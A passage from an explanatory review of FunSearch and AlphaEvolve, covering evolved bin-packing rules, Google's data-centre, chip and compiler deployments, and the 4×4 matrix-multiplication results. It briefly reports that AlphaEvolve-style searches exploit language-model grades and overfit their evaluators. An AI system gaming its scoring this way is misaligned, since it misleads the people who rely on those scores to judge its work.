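This is largest when the gap equals the size of the item. For an item of 40, an empty bin leaves a gap of 60, which scores 3.098. A gap of 26 scores 3.090 and a gap of 27 scores 3.102. EoH therefore scores a new bin above any gap from 2 to 26, but below larger gaps. The exponential term matters only for gaps of 0 or 1, which it gives very high scores. This is the same strategy again, except that the upper threshold depends on the size of the item. For an item of 30, EoH avoids only gaps from 2 to 12.

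The FunSearch supplement contains another example, a three-line heuristic for uniform items that uses a logarithm. For an item of 40, it accepts gaps up to 9, avoids gaps from 10 to 21, and treats all larger gaps as equally good. Neither formula looks like a pair of thresholds, and a reader who hadn't studied c12 might not think to look for them.

Evolved code can be easier to follow when the search starts from a familiar algorithm. Saketos and colleagues started with the Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's position and speed by combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. For measurements whose errors all fall on one side, their language model produced a version with about a third of the original's error. They could explain this version by comparing it with the original. Several small changes made it give more weight to the prediction and less to the measurement.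 A program from conventional genetic programming had almost as low an error, but it didn't resemble the Kalman filter and they found it harder to interpret. They also warn that the reasons behind the model's code become harder to see as the algorithms get more complex.

### A replacement with two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared strategy into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If placing the item in an open bin would leave a gap of at most a, the rule puts it in the bin where the gap would be smallest. Otherwise, it chooses among the open bins that would keep a gap of about b or more, using a standard heuristic (First Fit in one version, Worst Fit in another). If there are no such bins, it opens a new one.

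The table compares the gaps that each program accepts for an item of 40. The row for c14 is the approximate summary from experiments.

| Program | Items | Tight gaps accepted | Gaps avoided | Large gaps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | Uniform | 0–7 | 8–21 | 22 or more |
| FunSearch's logarithm rule | Uniform | 0–9 | 10–21 | 22 or more |
| Two-number rule, First Fit | Uniform | 0–5 | 6–23 | 24 or more |
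| c14 | Weibull | 0 | 1 to about 20 | above about 20 |
| EoH | Weibull | 0–1 | 2–26 | 27 or more |
| Two-number rule, Worst Fit | Weibull | 0–1 | 2–21 | 22 or more |

With these settings, the two-number rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. On Weibull items, it beat c14 by 0.12%, EoH by 0.15% and Best Fit by 3.39%. The margin over c14 is only about two bins in 2,000, so it is fairer to say that the simple rule matches c14. Several other pairs of numbers did about as well. All the experiments, including the search for good values of a and b, took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch typically needs about a million samples from its model.

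Herrmann and Pallez conclude that FunSearch found an effective strategy by trial and error, without producing a new concept. In their view, an "interesting idea" should explain why a method works and help people design others. They argue that their own rule does both, while the evolved programs do not.

They also concede two points that weaken this contrast. Knowing in advance that a better heuristic than Best Fit existed may have helped them find one, and not knowing whether a better solution exists is often a large part of the difficulty of research. Their study also followed the process that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had recommended, in which FunSearch generates a solution and researchers examine it for useful features. The same process had revealed the symmetry in the cap-set work.

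Herrmann and Pallez also say that the patterns they identified were "not explicitly encoded in the generated heuristics". This is true of c14 but not of c12, whose code contains both thresholds, 7 and 21. The two-number rule is close to a tidied version of that code.

### Performance on other kinds of items

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how well such heuristics work on items unlike their training data. They ran five standard heuristics and five written by language models, including c12, c14 and EoH, on 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. Best Fit came first overall, losing on only two datasets, and c12 came second.

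c12 probably ranked high more because it behaves like First Fit on many of the test problems than because of anything FunSearch discovered. The bins in those problems hold thousands of units, so an item rarely leaves a gap of 21 or less. c12's thresholds therefore give nearly every bin the same score, 0.99.

c14 had the highest average excess on every dataset. Across the whole collection, it used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with about 6% for Best Fit. It came last even on a dataset of Weibull items with bins of 100, where the sizes followed different Weibull distributions from the one in training. A copying error is an unlikely explanation, because the same code did very well on c14's original distribution, with an excess of 0.69% on sequences of 5,000 items against 4.14% for Best Fit.

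Sim and colleagues tried to improve the heuristics by using a standard tuning program to retune each one's constants on five sequences. This made little difference across the 12 datasets and made c12 worse on its own kind of items. On uniform sequences of 1,000 items, c12's excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above Best Fit's. Herrmann and Pallez had only two numbers to set, so they could try many combinations and see which worked.

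Their rule needs retuning for each kind of item too. With suitable values of a and b, it beat all the other heuristics they tried on several further distributions, but a fixed pair can do badly. For instance, if every item has size 1, the uniform version never fills a bin of capacity 150 beyond 126, because the next item would leave a gap in the forbidden range. It therefore uses about 19% more bins than necessary.

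Specialisation isn't necessarily a fault. Asta and colleagues argue that users often have items with particular characteristics and would benefit from a rule made for them, especially if a machine can make a new one with little effort when the items change. But somebody has to notice the change. An engineer who understands c12 knows that it relies on there being few items smaller than about 20 and can watch for them, but can't tell from c14's code what to watch for.

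### Had anyone studied these problems before?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known results on established open problems shows that a discovery is new. Herrmann and Pallez reply that this argument doesn't apply to the bin-packing results. Best Fit is a general-purpose rule that ignores the distribution of sizes, while FunSearch trained on that distribution. They found no earlier research on how a packer could exploit the distribution in online packing when sizes are Weibull, or uniform above a positive minimum. They suspect researchers had thought these cases too unimportant to study, or too easy to be worth publishing. If so, beating Best Fit on them would be weak evidence of a discovery.

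For uniform sizes, however, Özcan and Parkes had already studied exactly this kind of problem in 2011. They used a genetic algorithm to fill in a table with a score for every combination of item size and remaining space. With bins of 20 and items of 5 to 10, Best Fit filled bins to 91.5% on average, and their best table filled them to 98.4%. In 2016, Asta and colleagues extended the work to ten problems, one of which had the same sizes as c12's, with bins of 150 and items from 20 to 100. Their evolved tables beat First Fit, Best Fit and Worst Fit on all ten.

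So Herrmann and Pallez were wrong that nobody had studied such problems, but the earlier work strengthens their case against calling the result a discovery. An automated search had beaten Best Fit on c12's problem seven years before FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues discuss earlier evolved packing heuristics, including some that beat Best Fit by using a record of past items, but they don't mention these tables.

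Part of the explanation was also known. Özcan and Parkes noticed that their best table gave low scores to close but inexact fits, and explained that such fits leave unusable space. They found the rest of the table "spiky" and irregular, and doubted that a neat formula could capture it. For bins of 150, a table like this needs several thousand scores, while c12 has ten thresholds and the two-number rule has two. Herrmann and Pallez did not compare their rule with the evolved tables, so it is unclear how much packing efficiency, if any, the simpler rule loses.

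## What does AlphaEvolve produce, and how did Google check it before use?

Herrmann and Pallez could analyze FunSearch's bin-packing rules in detail because the code was public and anyone can generate the test items. Outsiders have much less to examine for AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe four improvements it made to Google's own computing systems but print the code for only one.

### Marked regions and proposed edits

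An AlphaEvolve user supplies code and puts special comments around the parts that the system may change. The rest stays fixed and connects those parts to the evaluator. The starting code has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant.

The prompt contains the current program, some earlier ones with their scores, and any background the user adds, such as equations or whole research papers. It can also include advice that a language model writes and AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly proposes many edits to the program, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposes better ones.

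In the white paper's illustrative example, AlphaEvolve works on a program that trains an image classifier. The language model first writes a short paragraph arguing that the classifier's network is too small and needs protection against overfitting. It then proposes replacement code that increases the network from three blocks to six and changes the training method. The written explanation could help a reviewer, but the evaluator scores only the code, so a good score doesn't show that the explanation is right.

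AlphaEvolve usually tests a new program in stages, starting with small tests that take little computing. Only promising programs go on to harder tests. Novikov and colleagues also say that AlphaEvolve needs few enough samples from its models that it is practical to spend about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, on evaluating one candidate.

Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, so they could make readability part of the score. The white paper doesn't say whether any of the four Google projects did this. Google Cloud's customer guide, *Quantify the optimization target*, now advises against using a language model's raw grades as the live score, partly because the search quickly finds ways to exploit them.

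The database uses islands, as FunSearch's does, and a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives program length and complexity as examples of traits that can define a type. If length defines the type, a short program can survive even when a longer one scores higher.

### Differences from FunSearch

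| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel or on AI chips |
| Scores | One | Several |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

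Davis found the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and wanted to know how Google DeepMind had achieved it. But fewer samples don't necessarily mean less computing, since a thousand candidates at 100 hours each would take 100,000 hours.

Davis doubted the claim about languages because he saw no sign that anyone had run AlphaEvolve on anything but Python. He seems to have missed two examples in the white paper, a circuit written in Verilog and some compiler-generated code. He was right, though, that FunSearch's language model could also write code in other languages.

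The researchers tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing or limiting them one at a time on two mathematical problems, finding ways to multiply matrices and arranging spheres around a central sphere. One reduced version always edited the original program instead of building on earlier improvements. Others lacked background in the prompt, lacked evolving advice, used only a small language model, or could change only one function. The full system did best, and the researchers concluded in the white paper that every part helped significantly.

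The researchers report no such test for the engineering problems, so nobody outside Google can tell whether finding a seven-line scheduling rule required a system as complex as AlphaEvolve. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods can compete with this kind of search.

### Four results inside Google

| Task | Form of the output | Reported gain | Code published? |
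|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | Seven-line Python function | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Yes |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Rule for choosing block sizes | 23% faster multiplication code, 1% less training time | No |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Edit to Verilog code | No figure given | No |
| Attention calculation on graphics processors (GPUs) | Edits to compiler-generated code | 32% faster core, 15% faster surrounding steps | No |

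### The scheduling rule

Data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of one resource while plenty of another remains. A machine with ten free processor cores and no free memory can't run another job, so the cores sit idle. The 0.7% in the table is capacity that would otherwise be wasted in this way.

With shorter names, AlphaEvolve's rule is:

```python
def score(job, free):
    cpu = job.cpu / free.cpu    # share of the free cores the job would use
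    mem = job.mem / free.mem    # share of the free memory it would use
    return -(cpu + mem + mem / cpu + cpu / mem)
```

The last two terms add up to 2 when `cpu` and `mem` are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines whose free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The other two terms favour machines with a lot of room. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory.

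| Free on the machine | `cpu` | `mem` | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.5 | −3.25 |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |

The machine with 16 cores scores lower than the one with 8, although both have the same memory. After taking the job, the 16-core machine would have 12 cores but only 16 GB left, so some of its cores would be more likely to be stranded.

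More surprisingly, the machine in the last row gets the lowest score, even though it fits the job exactly and would leave no resources stranded. FunSearch's bin-packing rules, by contrast, put items in exact-fit bins whenever possible. Novikov and colleagues don't explain the difference. Leaving room on a machine may help when jobs finish at different times, or Borg's other objectives may compensate, since this score is only one factor in Borg's decisions.

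The original code gives the two shares the misleading names `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, although "residual" normally means what is left over. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule favours tight fits, when it favours roomy machines. The code also divides by zero if a job asks for no memory or no processor time. Presumably Google's jobs always ask for some of both, or the production version handles that case separately.

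AlphaEvolve evaluated candidate rules in a simulator that used past records of jobs and machines. Google then tested the winning rule on more recent records that the search had not used. After installing the rule in all its data centres, Google measured the result, which agreed with the simulator's. A bad rule could have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine that was too small, because Borg excludes those machines first. The white paper credits four people with reviewing the project but does not describe what they examined.

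Anyone can calculate the rule's score for a machine and see why it balances the two resources. Explaining why it beats the old rule is much harder, because Google hasn't published the old rule, the simulator or the records. An outsider could test the new rule on another company's jobs, but that would not confirm the 0.7% figure.

Novikov and colleagues call the practical advantages of readable code essential for such an important system, but they give no results for the deep reinforcement learning approach they rejected. Since the code also performed better, we can't tell from the choice how much capacity Google would have given up for a readable rule.

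### Block sizes for training Gemini

Training a language model involves multiplying large matrices. A small program called a *kernel* does this on Google's AI chips (Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs) by splitting each multiplication into blocks. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that chooses the block size based on the dimensions of the matrices.

Suppose one side of a matrix has 600 entries. Two blocks 512 wide would cover 1,024 entries, leaving 41% of the space empty. Three blocks 256 wide would leave only 22% empty, but smaller blocks can mean moving data more often. The best block size also depends on the chip's memory, the compiler and what other calculations run at the same time, so engineers find it hard to write rules for choosing it.

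The researchers collected matrix dimensions from people who used the kernel. AlphaEvolve tuned its rule for choosing block sizes on half of them by timing the kernel on real TPUs, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. For correctness, they relied on the fact that changing the block size leaves the mathematical operation the same. Changing the block size can change the order of additions, and so the rounding, but they don't discuss this.

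The rule is now in use, so AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the model family that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. This kind of tuning used to take engineers several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues. They don't print the rule or say how long it is. Even if it were short, a reader would need detailed knowledge of the chip to see why it chooses one block size over another.

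### Fewer bits in a circuit

AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimised. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, for instance, needs only nine bits for the sum, because each number is at most 255 and the sum is at most 510. If it stored the sum in ten bits, the tenth would always be zero, and removing it would save space and power.

A hardware engineer could probably follow a change like this easily, but would also have to confirm that no other part of the chip can send larger numbers to the edited circuit. The information needed to check this may be far from the edited lines.

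Of the four changes, this one has the most clearly documented human check. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit still worked correctly. The white paper names four people who verified and validated it, but doesn't say whether they used proof, simulation or both.

Novikov and colleagues also report, though the announcement does not, that the tools that later turn Verilog into a physical circuit independently found the same simplification. The finished chip would therefore probably have had it anyway, and AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

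### Edits to compiler-generated code

*Attention* is the calculation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. Engineers write it in a fairly high-level language, and a compiler translates it in several steps into instructions for a GPU. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code produced between those steps. That code was probably the hardest of the four outputs to read, because it exists mainly for debugging and engineers don't normally edit it.

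Google compared each proposed version with the original on random inputs, a test that can miss rare failures. For example, attention calculates exponentials, and e⁸⁹ is already too large for the usual 32-bit number format. Standard code avoids this overflow by first subtracting the largest value from every value. An edit that removed the subtraction would still give the right answers on small random numbers but fail on large ones.

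The random tests weren't enough on their own. According to the white paper, human experts "rigorously confirmed" that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. That would make it verified in the sense used here, but the paper doesn't explain how they confirmed it, and outsiders have neither the code nor a proof to check.

The speedup applies to one configuration of one heavily used model. The white paper doesn't say that Google put this code into production. The announcement suggests a more cautious use, in which experts study such edits to find bottlenecks and then add the improvements to their own code.

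### What Google did not publish

Davis wrote that he couldn't evaluate the Google deployments in depth, partly because Google had given too little information and partly because he lacked the expertise. His list of missing information mostly concerns the mathematical work, where AlphaEvolve had tried over 50 problems and Google had described only the 13 on which it beat the previous record. He asked for:

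- the problems on which it had not found an improvement
- the human time spent on each problem
- the number of attempts with different settings
- the computing resources used, for failures as well as successes

The same questions apply to the engineering work. The white paper reports four successes but not how many problems the team tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Davis also pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many adjustable settings, so it was hard to know how well it would work for someone without its developers' experience.

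### A compiler rule that outsiders can read

In a later project, *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write decision rules for LLVM's compiler. The paper prints two of the rules in full, which gives readers far more to examine. The rules control *inlining*, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining a long function that a program calls in ten places makes the program bigger. If the program calls it in only one place, inlining can make the program smaller, because the compiler can then delete the original.

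The compiler checks whether it may inline a call before it applies the rule, so a bad rule can make a program large or slow but can't make it give wrong answers. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, AlphaEvolve's rule for size reduced the average size by 8.79% compared with LLVM's standard rule. The neural network Google was already using reduced it by 8.52%. AlphaEvolve's readable code therefore performed no worse than the network here, although the network was about two years old.

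The inlining rule has 143 lines, while LLVM's own has 2,115. It gives each function a threshold, starting at 25, and adds or subtracts points for various features. It inlines the function if a weighted count of its instructions is below the threshold. The code has comments throughout, and a programmer who knows LLVM can follow it.

But the comments can be misleading. One bonus is for arguments whose type exactly matches what the function expects, which Chen and colleagues describe as a sign that the code can be simplified. In LLVM the types always match at this point, because the lookup that finds the function returns nothing if they differ. So the bonus just adds 7 points for every argument.

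The code also contains a bug that can't affect the benchmarks. If a programmer has asked to keep a function small, the rule subtracts 20 from the threshold, leaving 5. To keep the threshold from falling below zero, the code takes the larger of zero and the result. But the threshold is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, so subtracting too much makes it wrap around to about 4.3 billion.

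The published numbers never trigger this bug. But an engineer might raise the penalty from 20 to 26 to make the compiler inline less, and a comment in the code suggests this kind of tuning. For a function with no arguments that is called from several places, the threshold would then jump to about 4.3 billion, and the compiler would inline the function however long it was. Benchmarks of the original rule couldn't reveal the bug, but an experienced C++ programmer could find it by reading the code.

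Chen and colleagues warn that short code isn't necessarily easy to maintain, though for a different reason. Their rule considers only size, and one that balanced size and speed might have to be much longer. Their separate rule for speed made the compiler itself 0.61% faster. A reader can follow its fairly simple logic, but an automatic tuner chose its numbers, so the reader can't see why, for example, functions that contain vector instructions get a bonus of 97.

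In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to decide which values the compiler handles first when it assigns them to registers. The search ended with a rule that gives every value the same priority and comes within 0.15% of the performance of LLVM's elaborate rule. The new rule is about as interpretable as a program can be, and its performance suggests that the elaborate rule added very little in that setting.

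### Later deployments

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also improved how Spanner, Google's large database system, reorganises stored data, which cut the extra data written to disk by 20%. New compiler strategies, probably the inlining work, had reduced the storage that software needs by nearly 9%.

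In the update, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes a new circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next TPUs. The 2025 circuit change was easy to understand, at least from its description, but this one apparently surprised experts, so it would be especially useful to know how they checked it. The update doesn't include that information or the code for any of these results.

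### Customers and open-source versions

Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers from December 2025 and to everyone from 9 July 2026. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) presents human-readable output as part of what customers get. Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts, while customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines.

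A customer has the output program, the evaluator and the test data, so they can check far more than an outsider can about Google's deployments. But the customer is also responsible for getting the evaluator right. Google Cloud advises customers to give any incorrect program a failing score, however fast it is, and to test winning models or data pipelines on data that the search hasn't used.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes several customers. The software company JetBrains says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. The quantum-computing company qBraid says it got "something we could read, verify, and understand". The payments company Klarna searched nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".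 Google chose these quotations to promote the product, so they show that some customers review the code, but they don't show how often the review finds problems.

Researchers who want to study the search itself can use open-source versions. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve within weeks of Google's announcement. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) criticises earlier systems for being closed and needing thousands of samples, and reports a better result than AlphaEvolve's on a circle-packing problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its open system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under equal conditions, but has to rely on Google's reported numbers for AlphaEvolve.

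These versions let anybody inspect every prompt, edit and score in a run. *The Little Scientist* (2026) used three of them and found that the final programs, which had nearly perfect scores, did worse on real data than programs from the middle of the same runs. Nobody outside Google can look for the same pattern in the scheduling or chip-design runs, because Google hasn't published the intermediate programs.

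## Which of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results were new?

Google did not publish most of the evidence for AlphaEvolve's engineering results, but it did publish the mathematical objects that AlphaEvolve found, so anyone can check that they are correct. Determining which were new, and how much the new ones matter, is harder. Most of the attention went to a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

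### Counting multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians inch closer to matrix multiplication goal* (2021), Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could do it with fewer, and then found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has entries a11, a12, a21 and a22, the second has b11 and so on, and the answer has c11 and so on, the method is:

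```
p1 = a11 × (b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) × b22
p3 = (a21 + a22) × b11
p4 = (a12 − a22) × (b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22) × (b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 × (b21 − b11)
p7 = (a21 − a11) × (b11 + b12)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6      c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are −2, 24, 35, −30, 65, 8 and 22. The answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which matches the ordinary method.

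The method saves work only on larger matrices, because for 2×2 matrices it needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four. A 4×4 matrix splits into four 2×2 blocks, and the same formulas work if the letters stand for blocks instead of numbers. That takes seven block multiplications of seven products each, or 49 products in total, where the ordinary method takes 64. Multiplying two large blocks is much more work than adding them, so the number of products determines how fast the total work grows as matrices get larger.

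Strassen's method needs seven times as many products each time the matrix size n doubles, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. A method with 48 products for 4×4 matrices needs 48 times as many each time the size quadruples, which lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, it needs about 255 million products, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1.07 billion for the ordinary method.

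### A method as a table of numbers

Three short lists of coefficients describe each of Strassen's products. For p1, the first list has a 1 for a11, the second has a 1 for b12 and a −1 for b22, and the third has a 1 for c12 and a 1 for c22, because p1 is added to both. The whole method is a table of seven rows, one for each product.

Mathematicians call this table a *tensor decomposition*. The tensor is a three-dimensional grid of numbers with one cell for each combination of an a entry, a b entry and a c entry. A cell contains 1 if the correct formula for that c entry includes that a entry times that b entry, and 0 otherwise. The table splits this grid into a sum of simple grids, one for each multiplication in the algorithm.

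A reader can check a cell by multiplying the three coefficients in each row of the table and adding up the results. The cell for a11, b11 and c22 should be 0, because c22 does not depend on a11. Only p5 and p7 both combine a11 with b11 and contribute to c22. p5 gives 1 and p7 gives −1, so the sum is 0.

For 4×4 matrices, the grid has 4,096 cells and AlphaEvolve's table has 48 rows, so a computer can check every cell with exact arithmetic. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* did an equivalent check, expanding the formulas symbolically and finding that they matched ordinary matrix multiplication. So the method is verified in the sense used here, but the table doesn't show why 48 products are enough or whether 47 might be.

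### The program that found the table

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such tables by gradient descent. The program starts with random coefficients, measures how far the resulting grid is from the correct one, and repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. This gives values such as 0.4997, so the evaluator rounds each one to the nearest multiple of 0.5 to get an exact method. A program scores well if it finds methods that need few products and succeeds from many random starting points.

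Novikov and colleagues started the search from a standard optimiser and published the changes AlphaEvolve made to it over 15 rounds of edits. The evolved program adds random noise, penalises coefficients that are far from whole or half numbers, and alternately loosens and tightens a limit on their size. A specialist would recognise most of these techniques but could hardly predict from the code that combining them would reach 48 multiplications.

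Some of the code also does something different from what its comments suggest. One part, labelled "hallucination loss", replaces randomly chosen coefficients with noise to encourage exploration. But the program has already built the grid from the original coefficients, so the replacements never affect the main error. They only make two of the penalties ignore the original coefficients for that step. Another part takes the smaller of the rounding errors in a complex number's real and imaginary parts, so it treats 0.5 + 0.3i as a perfect half number.

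These oddities might even help the search. They can't make the final method wrong, because checking the table doesn't depend on the program that produced it.

AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes, but not all 14 were separate discoveries. For example, it reduced the number needed to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix from 98 to 96. This follows from its reduction from 49 to 48 for two 4×4 matrices, because a 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side.

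### Fewer than 48 products, under conditions

People already knew how to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 products or fewer. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd noticed that

r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ = (r₁ + s₂)(r₂ + s₁) − r₁r₂ − s₁s₂.

The right-hand side has three products instead of two, but r₁r₂ depends only on the row of the first matrix and s₁s₂ only on the column of the second, so each can be reused. A 4×4 multiplication needs two new products for each of the 16 entries, two for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970, and Andreas Rosowski gave another method that uses 46 in 2019.

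These methods assume that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding Winograd's formula gives s₂r₂ where the answer needs r₂s₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks, so nobody can apply these methods to blocks and repeat the saving at every level. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, without naming the methods. Their claim is about methods that work on blocks. AlphaEvolve had not found the fewest multiplications for 4×4 matrices in general, though readers who saw only the headline could easily think it had.

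AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 system, treated the search as a game in which each move subtracts one product's contribution from the grid, and the player tries to make every cell zero in as few moves as possible. It had already found a method with 47 products, but that method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A method that is correct modulo 2 can fail for ordinary numbers. For instance, Strassen's method still works modulo 2 without its minus signs, but in ordinary arithmetic the cell for a11, b11 and c22 becomes 2 instead of 0.

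Davis reports that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because the team could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

### Removing the complex numbers

A drawback of AlphaEvolve's 48-product method is that its coefficients include complex numbers, which involve i, the square root of −1. Davis pointed out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. He calculated that the method could therefore need from 50 to 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers, depending on how many of the 48 products were complex. He doubted that it had much practical value or theoretical interest.

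The objection about real matrices didn't last long. Later that month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, turned AlphaEvolve's table into one with only rational coefficients. They used the fact that a person can change the coordinates of a matrix multiplication without changing the number of products. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

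(U A V⁻¹)(V B W⁻¹) = U (AB) W⁻¹.

Multiplying by fixed matrices such as U changes only the coefficients in the table, so every choice of U, V and W gives another valid method with 48 products. Dumas and colleagues showed that a suitable choice can introduce complex numbers into Strassen's method, which doesn't need them. They then found a choice that removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method.

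The new version works in any number system that allows division by 2, and it needs 48 real multiplications for real matrices. Dumas and colleagues also removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's 63-product method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix. They described symmetries of the 48-product table, which are changes of coordinates that only reorder its rows, but they say that little is known about where such symmetries come from.

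Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, but Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that a similar result had already appeared. In a follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic say that the earlier method requires complex numbers. No change of coordinates can therefore turn one method into the other. AlphaEvolve's method was new, but it may not have been the first with 48 multiplications.

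| Method for 4×4 matrices | Products | Numbers it works for | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970, and Rosowski, 2019 | 46 | Any ordinary numbers | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 only | Yes, modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex, including real | Yes |
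| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any that allow division by 2 | Yes |

When Dumas and colleagues revised their first paper in July 2026, they still listed 47 only for arithmetic modulo 2 and similar systems.

Davis's doubts about practical value have held up better. Strassen's method as written above takes about 7n^2.807 operations, including additions. Dumas and colleagues report that their first rational method takes about 8.19n^2.792, so it needs fewer operations than Strassen's only when the matrices have more than about 38,000 rows. A more elaborate version reduces the 8.19 to 7, though similar rearrangements also reduce the operation count of Strassen's method.

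Fast methods can also accumulate rounding errors, because they add and subtract intermediate results that should cancel. The 2026 variant reduces these errors but takes more operations, about 9.88n^2.792. In tests on random matrices, it was more accurate than earlier fast methods.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

For very large matrices, 2.792 was never close to the record. Mathematicians had reached a lower exponent, 2.780, by 1979. They write ω (omega) for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the upper bounds since 1969, including these:

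| Year | Source | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |

Progress after 1990 came from refining one approach, the *laser method*. It starts with a tensor that takes little computation, combines many copies of it, and discards parts until only separate matrix multiplications remain. The researcher chooses how much of each part to keep. Every valid set of choices proves an upper bound on ω, so finding a better bound becomes a numerical optimisation problem.

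In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They first rewrote the problem to run efficiently on graphics processors, which let them analyse a larger version with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000. Their own gradient-based optimiser improved the old record by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then edited the optimiser, testing each version for about five hours on one processor, and this brought the total improvement to about 0.000162. People had therefore made roughly 60% of the improvement before AlphaEvolve started.

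The researchers rounded the solution to fractions and recalculated the bound with exact arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the optimiser. They don't print AlphaEvolve's edits, so readers can't use them to learn what improved the result.

On 6 October, Zadeh reported a slightly lower bound of 2.371159. He used the same framework but with a standard optimiser adapted to this problem, and needed only 212,820 adjustable numbers. He built on Dupont and colleagues' formulation and might not have reached this bound without it, but his result shows that their optimiser, even after AlphaEvolve's edits, hadn't found the best solution available.

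By then, proofs based on a new idea had improved on both results. Dupont and colleagues had written that larger improvements probably needed new mathematics. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) cites a proof that even a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to the usual starting tensor, cannot give a bound below 2.3078. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs went below that figure, establishing a bound of 2.258 in late September and 9/4 (2.25) in early October.

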